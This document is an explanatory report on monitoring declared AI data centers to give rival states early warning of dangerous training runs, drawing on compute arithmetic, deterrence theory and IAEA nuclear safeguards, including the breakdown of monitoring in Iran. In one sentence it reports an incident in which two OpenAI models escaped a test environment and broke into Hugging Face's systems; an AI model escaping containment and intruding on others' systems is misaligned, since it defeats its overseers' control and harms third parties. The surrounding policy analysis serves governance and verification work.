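# Monitoring declared AI data centers to give rival states early warning

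## What is early-warning monitoring of data centers, and how does it differ from checking compliance?

Early-warning monitoring of AI data centers is a proposed arrangement between rival states. Each side declares its large computing sites, an outside or joint monitor observes them, and the monitor quickly tells the other side if a dangerous activity starts. The other side then has time to ask questions, protest, or, in the worst case, act against the site. No rival states have such an arrangement. The idea draws on strategists' writing about how states might deter each other from rushing to achieve AI dominance, and on technical researchers' writing about how to verify AI treaties. These two bodies of writing overlap less than one might expect.

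### The computing that a monitor would watch

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, developers feed the model huge amounts of data while a program adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs improve. A training run is one such computation from start to finish, and it often lasts weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and inference both need AI chips, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), though some companies design their own AI chips.

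Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings with a shared owner or operator and hardware specialized for AI. As a rule of thumb, it counts buildings as nearby if they are less than 10 kilometers apart.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual calculations that the chips perform. The total is a simple product:

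$C = N \times R \times u \times t$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $R$ the peak number of operations per second for each chip, $u$ the fraction of that peak which the chips reach in practice, and $t$ the duration in seconds. Take round numbers: 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, running at 40 percent of peak. Together they perform $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. They reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in just under three days and $10^{25}$ in about 29 days. For comparison, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer in a hurry needs more chips, and a developer with few chips needs more time, so a run of a given size leaves either a large site or a long one to observe. (Better algorithms weaken this, because they let a developer reach the same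 capability with less computation.)

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for computing hardware. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Nobody can keep a site that large secret for long, and Epoch AI finds such sites without any government's help, using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It often infers their power capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside. About 80 percent of the time, its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's tracking covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. It has also estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia,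 at 7 percent of that of the largest American site.

The other 56 percent is difficult to account for, because sites below about 100 megawatts are harder to find and their capacity adds up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellites can easily reveal undeclared data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), by contrast, expect in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that covert sites will be difficult to detect, partly because several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share one training run. They would rather track chips from the factory onward. Epoch AI's experience fits both views, since it can easily find gigawatt sites but not small ones. Monitoring declared sites does not solve the problem of undeclared ones, because monitors can report only on places they can access.

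Observers who locate a data center still know little about what happens inside it. It can run many jobs at once or rent space to many customers, and its power capacity doesn't show how much power it is actually using. From a satellite, a site that serves a chatbot to millions of people looks much like one that is training the chatbot's successor. Inside, chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates to the weights, while chips that answer text queries send out very little data. One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising proposals uses this difference. It would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside so slow that they can carry only the text of answers.

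### The deterrence theory behind the proposal

The best-known explanation for why a state would open its own sites in exchange for information about a rival's training run is the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, set it out in March 2025 with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI.

Suppose one state comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Its rivals' survival is at risk if it loses control of the system, and also if it keeps control, because it may then gain power that even a nuclear arsenal cannot offset. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. The first state can foresee this and holds back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result with mutual assured destruction between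 nuclear powers. They describe actions that escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to physical strikes and wider hostilities. They argue that this is already the default condition between AI powers, even without a treaty, because data centers are so hard to protect.

MAIM depends on states being able to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. A state that cannot do so may attack a site that runs a consumer service, or may miss the project it fears. Some critics object that rivals cannot observe AI progress well enough for MAIM to work at all. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem and argue that a state able to sabotage a rival's project can use that threat to demand transparency measures "such as inspection". It would then not have to rely on spies alone when deciding whether sabotage is justified. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty, under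 which states allowed each other's unarmed aircraft to fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments.

Their most novel suggestion is to use AI systems as inspectors. An AI inside the data center would read the code and the commands, and send out only a short report or a "simple compliance verdict". In the strictest version, the outside world would get only a yes-or-no answer on whether the facility is creating new destabilizing models. A human inspector might unintentionally pick up trade secrets and carry them home, which an AI limited to a single narrow output could not do, at least in principle. The three authors call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

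The same paper discusses cameras and in-person visits for a different purpose, in its chapter on keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Tamper-evident video feeds would confirm that declared chips are still on the site. Round-the-clock video could also help a worried rival, for instance by showing that a lot of new equipment has arrived, but it cannot show what the equipment is computing.

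A "compliance verdict" requires rules to check against, but MAIM is supposed to work without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues write of projects that abide by "declared constraints", which suggests that the host sets its own limits and the inspector checks them. But they also list the definition of escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy solution. A device can give a useful yes-or-no answer only if someone has specified what it should check, and nobody has yet done so. The rules would also have to cover inference as well as training, because the development that worries Hendrycks and colleagues most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. Their illustration involves running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, which is inference.

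### How warning and compliance come apart

Compliance verification is a better-developed idea than early-warning monitoring. Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting work on superintelligence, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, describes a routine in which the host declares what it owns and what it runs, and a verifier periodically checks the declarations. It treats any punishment as a separate step, taken by someone other than the verifier.

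Early-warning monitoring might use the same instruments in the same building as compliance monitoring, but it looks for activity that a rival would need to hear about before it is finished, rather than for broken rules. A host can exceed a computing limit by two percent while training a harmless model, which is a violation but not an emergency. It can also follow every rule while training a model that terrifies its neighbors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from an outwardly identical permitted one by measuring neutrons. There is no such physical test for dangerous AI, so both kinds of monitoring rely on proxies such as the number of operations. This is a smaller problem for compliance, because the parties have agreed to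 treat the proxy as the rule. It is a central problem for early warning, because an alarm about a large but harmless training run is a false alarm.

Checking compliance also requires a limit that the parties have accepted, whereas early warning can work without one. Fujimoto and Benz, who doubt that the time for AI arms control has come, point to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which aimed to lower risk through transparency and cooperation and set no ceilings on weapons. Early warning is a similar measure. No state has to give up a training run, but the parties still have a good deal to negotiate. They must agree on which sites to declare, who may enter them, and what kinds of events the monitor should report.

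Speed matters to both, though in different degrees. Let $T$ be the time from the start of a dangerous run to the moment when a response would come too late, and $D$ the delay before the monitor detects the run and reports it. The lead time is then

$L = T - D$

and the warning is of use only if $L$ is longer than the recipient needs to decide and act. In the example above, 10,000 chips reached $10^{24}$ FLOP in three days. If that were the dangerous level, a monitor who checked the site once a month would usually deliver the news after the end. A treaty body could still work with the late finding. Its members could impose sanctions, or stop keeping their own side of the bargain. As a warning it would be worthless. (Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and set themselves explicit timeliness goals.)

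What about proof? A finding of non-compliance is an accusation against a state, and it has to survive that state's denials. Baker and colleagues accordingly suggest a slow climb when the evidence is ambiguous: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, ask for a temporary pause, and only then impose partial penalties. A warning can go out on much weaker evidence, but how weak depends on what people do with it. Suppose that a missed detection costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of a dangerous run satisfies

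$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$

If missing a run does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever it puts the probability of a run above 10 percent. That threshold may be about right when an alarm leads to a telephone call. When an alarm could lead to an attack on a data center, a false one does far more harm, so the threshold should be higher. The standard of proof for early warning therefore depends on how the recipient will react.

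Compliance findings and early warnings also go to different recipients. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have an Executive Council govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent violations to states, primarily through the UN Security Council. Bodies like these take time to deliberate, but a warning has to reach officials of the rival government who can act on it within hours. It should probably reach the host at the same time, because the host can explain what was detected. Under MAIM, the rival's officials also have the means of sabotage, so it is unclear whether a warning would calm a crisis or start one.

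### The same run, seen twice

In a hypothetical case, a declared site has the same 10,000 chips, and its host has described it as serving a chatbot. The site begins a large, unannounced training run at midnight on Monday, and the monitor detects it by noon.

Assume first that the MIRI draft is in force. It requires approval for any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP and prohibits runs above $10^{24}$. At $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, the site passed the lower limit after 42 minutes and will pass the upper one late on Wednesday. The compliance monitor preserves the records, asks the host what the chips were doing, and may re-run part of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. Weeks later it reports whether the host broke the treaty's rules, a question that would not arise without a treaty. The host broke them even if it stopped the run on Tuesday and the half-trained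 model was useless, because it never had approval.

For example, an early-warning monitor might report at noon on Monday that a large job of unknown purpose has started at a site without notice. The rival government calls the host. The host might reply that it is retraining an old model for a hospital network, and let the monitor confirm this. The matter could then be closed by evening without anyone having to decide whether the host had done wrong. If the host instead refuses to answer, the rival knows it has about two and a half days before the run reaches $10^{24}$ FLOP.

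If instead there were no treaty limit, and the host announced in advance a run a hundred times larger, a compliance monitor would have no violation to report, but the run could be the most important thing an early-warning monitor ever reports.

### Borrowed designs

Nearly all the relevant published designs were written for checking compliance. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers, from satellite imagery to reports by the chips themselves. They write that verification should ideally provide "early and reliable warning signs" before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and they cite a 1946 US government report on atomic energy as a forerunner. But they mean warning that somebody is breaking an agreement. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, some in the chips, some in devices attached to them,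 and some that depend on people such as whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart, and the later MIRI draft treaty, also start from a rule and set out how to check it. That any of this could be used for early warning is an inference, which is safer for some parts than for others.

The hardware used to check compliance also works well for early warning. A power meter gives the same readings for either purpose, and a resident inspector can telephone a warning as easily as write a quarterly report. The methods of analysis carry over less well. Several are forms of compute accounting, in which the host shows that its declared jobs explain nearly all the hours its chips could have worked, leaving too few for a forbidden run. This accounting is completed at the end of a period and was not designed to raise an alarm during one. A warning system would need the same data continuously, and a rule for deciding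 when an unexplained gap is large enough to report.

The technology for both early warning and compliance checking is immature. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research and development before use. Baker and colleagues expect that people could circumvent chip-based and device-based methods until research and development makes substantial progress, but think methods that rely on people could start with relatively little preparation. If states wanted a first warning system soon, it would probably consist mostly of inspectors.

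### Where the idea stands in late 2026

The political obstacle is at least as large. Scher and colleagues concede that the will to adopt their treaty does not yet exist. Early warning would require less of governments because it would not stop anyone's research, but no pair of rivals has adopted it either.

The attitude of people inside the AI companies has changed. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The signatories warn that AI research may soon become automated and move beyond human control. They state that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They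 ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. The statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes at length, thought the text played down the danger.

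The statement is encouraging for early warning, but only indirectly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a follow-up published about a week later, uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability. Checking that developers obey such a limit is compliance work. Other proposals from the same summer also lean toward compliance. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* would place inspectors alongside data center staff so that an unapproved training run would be very hard to conduct unnoticed. If governments pay for such tools, a warning system could use many of them. But the signatories were asking for a way to slow down together, and a state that fears a rival will race ahead may need warning long before anyone has agreed on limits.

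## How do nuclear inspectors try to give timely warning?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has worked on a version of the lead-time problem since the 1970s. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let IAEA inspectors check that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. The agency calls these checks *safeguards*. Their objective in its standard agreement is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking the material for weapons or unknown purposes.

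The agreement does not define "timely" or "significant". In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Cochran (2005) recounts how a group of technical advisers proposed numbers for both in 1977. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The advisers also proposed probabilities for detecting a diversion and for raising a false alarm. Anyone designing a warning system for data centers would need to set values for the same four quantities.

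### From a quantity of material to a deadline

Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically to a few percent for power stations and to about 90 percent for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a state can extract it from the spent fuel through a chemical process called *reprocessing*. Making these materials usable in a weapon can take days or months depending on their form, so the agency works out a deadline for each form.

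The calculation starts with a *significant quantity*. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The amount allows for losses during manufacture.

The *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes the worst case, in which the state already has every plant it needs, has practiced with dummy materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. The estimate leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

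The third step is the *timeliness goal*, the longest time that should pass between a diversion and its detection. An earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, sets goals of one month, three months and one year, on the principle that detection time should roughly match conversion time. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) confirms that the agency still uses the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium. The table combines the 2022 quantities and conversion times with the earlier edition's goals.

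| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal: plutonium, uranium-233, or highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 8 kg of plutonium, 8 kg of uranium-233, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
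| Uranium below 20 percent; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goal then determines how often inspectors visit. If a state might take a whole significant quantity at once, inspectors must check the stock at least as often as the goal requires. A state might also take a little at a time, and for that the agency relies on accounts that it closes about once a year. The basic sum is

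$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE$

where MUF is "material unaccounted for", $PB$ the stock at the beginning of the period, $X$ what came in, $Y$ what went out, and $PE$ the stock at the end. For things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, the answer should be zero. For powders, liquids and gases it almost never is, because every measurement has an error. The glossary expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent at a plant that reprocesses plutonium. If such a plant handles 800 kg a year, the uncertainty is 8 kg, a full significant quantity.

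Inspectors also cannot measure everything, so they take samples. The glossary gives the number of items to check as

$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$

with $N$ the number of items in the store, $\beta$ the risk of missing a diversion that the agency will accept, and $D$ the smallest number of items that a diverter would have to empty. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A diverter needs at least four of them to get 8 kg. If the agency accepts a 10 percent risk of a miss, the formula gives 43.8, and inspectors have to measure 44 containers. The calculation depends on the 8 kg, since without a goal quantity there is no $D$.

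The agency may relax its timeliness goals for a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. According to Cochran, limited money and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

### Can inspections of weapon-usable material warn anyone?

In the table, the one-month detection goal for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal is longer than the conversion time of 7 to 10 days. A state that takes metal the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the next one, so the lead time from the previous section, $L = T - D$ (where $D$ is the delay before detection), would be negative.

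Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found this mismatch puzzling. He thought the 7-to-10-day estimate of conversion time was reasonable, because Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. His more serious objection was that even the conversion time is too short for a response. IAEA staff could not finish a report to their board in that time, let alone have the board refer the matter to the UN Security Council and wait for diplomatic pressure to work. Inspecting more often would not fix this, because even a monitor with no delay would give only 7 to 10 days of notice.

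The US Congress had already tried to write a stricter standard into law. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, when another country asks to reprocess fuel that the United States supplied, officials must judge whether approval would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of any diversion, well before a state without nuclear weapons could turn the material into an explosive. Senator John Glenn, a principal sponsor, told colleagues that no part of the bill mattered more for preventing proliferation.

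A long dispute followed over how strictly to read those words. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, argues that Congress wanted officials to judge each request as it arose, because technology and politics change and a government can't know today whether reprocessing will be safe in 30 years. He accuses the executive branch of dismantling the restrictions between 1978 and 1996, chiefly by giving Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community long-term consent in advance. In *B-219816* (1988), a legal opinion that Glenn had requested, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found the executive's reading of the standard legally permissible. But it saw reason to scrutinize advance approvals carefully when a state without nuclear weapons would do the reprocessing or receive the plutonium.

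The wording gives the executive some latitude, because timely warning comes first "among all the factors" in the passage GAO quotes in a later discussion of Japan. Officials may therefore weigh other factors, such as how far they trust the state concerned, but trust does not lengthen the time needed to convert plutonium for a bomb. Cochran's figures suggest that once a state has separated plutonium in its stores, no inspection system can give warning early enough for diplomacy to stop the first bomb. The remedy would be to keep the plutonium from accumulating.

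Supporters of safeguards can reply that an alarm can be useful even if it comes after the bomb is built. The glossary lists deterrence as an aim, and a state may hold back if it expects to be caught within a month, with only one weapon. It may also lack some of the facilities and experience that the worst case assumes. These are fair points about compliance, but they are less reassuring to a neighboring state that wants time to act.

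### Instruments that work between visits

An inspector who visits once a month needs to know what happened between visits. The oldest instrument for this is the seal, which shows whether someone has opened a container but does not lock it. Passive seals have no electronics and carry a unique number and markings that inspectors check on site or at headquarters. Active seals continuously test a loop of wire or fiber-optic cable, log every opening, and protect the log with cryptography. Cameras cover rooms and doorways where material could move.

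Other sensors take measurements unattended. At some reactors, a detector counts each bundle of spent fuel as it leaves the core. At some research reactors, another instrument calculates thermal power from the temperature and flow of the coolant, and the power readings can reveal whether the operator has used the reactor to make undeclared plutonium. Tamper-indicating enclosures protect this equipment, and the agency authenticates the data to confirm which device they came from.

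If the host state agrees, the equipment can send its data to IAEA headquarters or a regional office. The data includes "state of health" information, which shows whether the device itself is working. Without this, a camera that fails the day after a visit could leave a month-long gap in the record. In some facilities, software also compares the operator's declarations with the sensor readings, and notifies the operator when they match and the next step may go ahead.

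The best-known recent instrument is the online enrichment monitor. The IAEA installed it in January 2016 at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, to check that Iran was enriching uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, the limit set by its 2015 nuclear deal with six powers and the European Union. As the agency explained at the time, a gamma-ray detector on a pipe measures the uranium-235 in the gas flowing through it, while pressure and temperature sensors determine the total amount of uranium. A computer in a sealed cabinet uses these measurements to calculate the enrichment level around the clock and transmits encrypted data. Previously, inspectors had to take samples and ship them to laboratories in Austria, and results could take three weeks or longer.

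That is a big reduction in $D$, although continuous measurement doesn't mean that someone is always checking the data. According to the IAEA's bulletin, its remote surveillance systems sent images and other data every day, and the daily volume was 25 percent larger than before the deal. But according to the European Leadership Network, a think tank, the enrichment monitors gave inspectors a historical record to assess when they visited. The agency carried out 432 inspections in Iran in 2019, and its inspectors were at several key sites almost daily. The agency was therefore likely to notice a change within days at most, as long as Iran kept letting inspectors in.

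According to the glossary, a broken seal or a gap in the video does not necessarily show that anyone has taken material. Inspectors find out by going to measure the material. Similarly, a sensor in a data center could give inspectors a reason to ask questions quickly, but they would usually need access to get the answer.

### How Iran's monitoring came apart

The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the deal's limits. On February 15, 2021, Iran wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency that it would stop its voluntary transparency measures on February 23. These measures included modern monitoring technologies, the long-term presence of inspectors, and the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information (United Nations, 2021). Associated Press' *UN watchdog* (2021) reported that after February 23 the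 agency could no longer get data from its enrichment monitors and electronic seals.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021) describes a temporary arrangement in which Iran agreed to keep the IAEA's cameras and other equipment running and to hand over the recordings at an unspecified later date. Complete recordings would eventually have let the agency reconstruct what had happened, but they could not provide any warning until Iran handed them over. The arrangement expired on June 24, 2021, after a few months. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticized Iran, Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed for the 2015 deal.

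Ordinary inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued, and on June 12, 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but that morning Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities. On June 22 the United States attacked three of them. The agency stopped its verification work when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Later that month the agency reminded Iran of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium and noted that its check of the material was already overdue.

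Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in August, and in September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for all of Iran's declared sites. Iran declared that agreement over on November 20, the day the agency's board passed a new resolution on Iran. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited nearly all of the facilities that the 2025 attacks had not hit, but none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed vehicles moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell from the images what the activity was for.

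On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped work there again. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, June 4, 2026) concludes that the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities, except Bushehr. Bushehr is among the least urgent facilities to inspect for a weapons program because it runs on Russian uranium enriched to only 4.5 percent.

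Little had changed by November. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was threatening further attacks, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. The agency had already answered in February that Iran could not make its obligations depend on the removal of threats. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Seventeen months after Iran had declared the Isfahan plant, the agency had not visited it and did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026).

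The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent in June 2025. If all of it were enriched to 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little more than ten significant quantities. Iran held it as uranium hexafluoride gas, a compound for which the glossary's conversion time is one to three weeks.

### Why a gap in the record stays open

The agency's 2026 reports on Iran describe a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Continuity of knowledge means an unbroken chain of evidence about an item. For example, an inspector measures a container of uranium once and seals it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector can rely on the old measurement. Cameras and sensors serve the same purpose for rooms and machines. Once the chain breaks, inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement to establish the item's current state.

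Inspectors can recover some of the knowledge they lost while they were away by measuring everything again. This establishes what is there now, but not what happened during their absence. Suppose inspectors returned to Isfahan and found 380 kg of the 440.9 kg. The rest might lie under rubble, or Iran might have moved it or enriched it further, and measuring the 380 kg could not show which. Even finding all 440.9 kg would not prove that Iran had produced nothing extra in the meantime.

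Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, are even harder to account for. Since February 2021, the agency has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes centrifuge parts and assembles and tests the machines. Even if inspectors counted every centrifuge in a declared plant, they would not know how many others Iran had built. They would have to rely on Iran's records for those years, with no independent recordings to check them against.

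A gap in monitoring would probably be worse at a data center than at an enrichment plant, because computing leaves little evidence behind. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in an enrichment plant and find microscopic particles that reveal past activity. Chips that trained a forbidden model may look the same afterward as they did before, and the host can store the model elsewhere as a file. Since a large site can finish a significant training run in days, even a short interruption in monitoring could hide one. Unless a trusted device had recorded the work at the time, a monitor would have only the host's logs. The rival would still learn something from an interruption, since the host would have to explain it, but a broken cable and a deliberate shutdown can look the same from outside.

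### What carries over to data centers

The agency's order of reasoning also works well for AI data centers. A designer of a warning system should first decide how much activity is dangerous, then estimate how quickly a state could finish it, and only then choose how often to take measurements. Many of the agency's practical methods are useful too, including tamper-indicating enclosures, authenticated data, and regular reports on whether the sensors work. Chips can be counted individually, so a missing one should show up in the accounts as clearly as a missing fuel rod.

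A monitor would have to estimate how much computing the chips perform, much as inspectors estimate amounts of powder or gas. The site in the previous section's example performs about $10^{25}$ operations in 29 days. If the monitor's estimate had the 1 percent uncertainty that the IAEA expects at a plutonium reprocessing plant, it could be off by about $10^{23}$ operations, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would require approval for a training run.

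The political setting also differs. The IAEA does its most intrusive work in states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons. States with recognized arsenals, such as the United States and China, accept safeguards under voluntary agreements, in which the agency picks sites from a list the state provides. Two leading AI powers would be asking each other for more than these agreements require.

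The largest difference is that no agreed quantity of computing equals a weapon. Experts dispute the nuclear figures too, and Cochran's organization proposed cutting those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about one eighth. But the nuclear figures rest on a physical property that does not change, so 8 kg of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1977. A limit on computing operations would slowly go out of date as algorithms improved.

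Governments could still negotiate a number, as in the MIRI draft, and revise it every year or so, but it would be a rule they had chosen rather than a measured threshold of danger. Setting it too low would cause frequent false alarms about ordinary commercial work, while a dangerous run could finish without warning if it were too high.

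## How much notice would a dangerous training run give?

An unannounced training run gives at most as much notice as it takes to complete, and usually much less, because the monitor and the rival government use up part of that time before anyone can respond. In the formula for lead time, $L = T - D$, the delay $D$ has three parts: the time $d$ that the monitor needs to detect the run, the time $a$ to assess whether it is dangerous, and the time $n$ to notify the other side. If the recipient then needs a time $r$ to decide and act, the warning is of use only when

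$d + a + n + r < T$

The deadline $T$ should probably be no later than the end of the run. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a finished model is only a file, about a terabyte for the top open models, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all, so a state that waits for the run to finish cannot be sure the model is gone. The deadline may be earlier, since a copy saved partway through the run could already be dangerous.

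In this illustrative example, a host starts a 90-day run without notice. The monitor detects it after 6 days, notification takes one day, and the rival government needs 21 days to decide and respond. The two columns differ only in the length of the assessment, which is 14 days in one and 77 in the other.

| Step completed | Quick assessment | Slow assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Day 6 | Day 6 |
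| Assessment | Day 20 | Day 83 |
| Notification | Day 21 | Day 84 |
| Decision and response | Day 42 | Day 105 |
| Margin before day 90 | 48 days | 15 days too late |

A team of outside evaluators worked at Anthropic for 77 days (11 weeks) to prepare *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The team was answering a broader question than whether one training run was dangerous, but it also had more help from the company than inspectors from a rival state could expect, including roughly 15 interviews with employees and internal data on unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

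If the host used twice as many chips and finished in 45 days, even the quick schedule would leave a margin of only three days, because diplomacy would take just as long.

The monitor could save time by notifying the rival before assessing the run. In the slow case, the rival would hear on day 7 that a large job was under way, and could prepare its options and then act on day 83. But its officials would wait 11 weeks for an explanation of the alarm.

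A host can give even more notice by announcing a run before it starts. Anthropic did something like this in November 2026, for reasons unrelated to early warning. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.) The statement appeared on November 30, which gave anyone worried about that run about a month's notice before it could begin.

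### The length and size of current runs

Training runs have been getting longer, which helps a monitor. According to Epoch AI, the runs behind notable models have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a growth factor of about 1.4 a year and projects that frontier runs could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Working back from 2029 at that rate gives a little over four months for a frontier run in 2026, but the interval is so wide that this is only a rough guess.

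The amount of computing a run needs is a better guide to how fast a hurried state could finish it. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many of them far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, notes that these include models that advanced the frontier. The largest models may have needed more. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, estimates $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Claude Fable 5 and guesses $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ for the run due in January.

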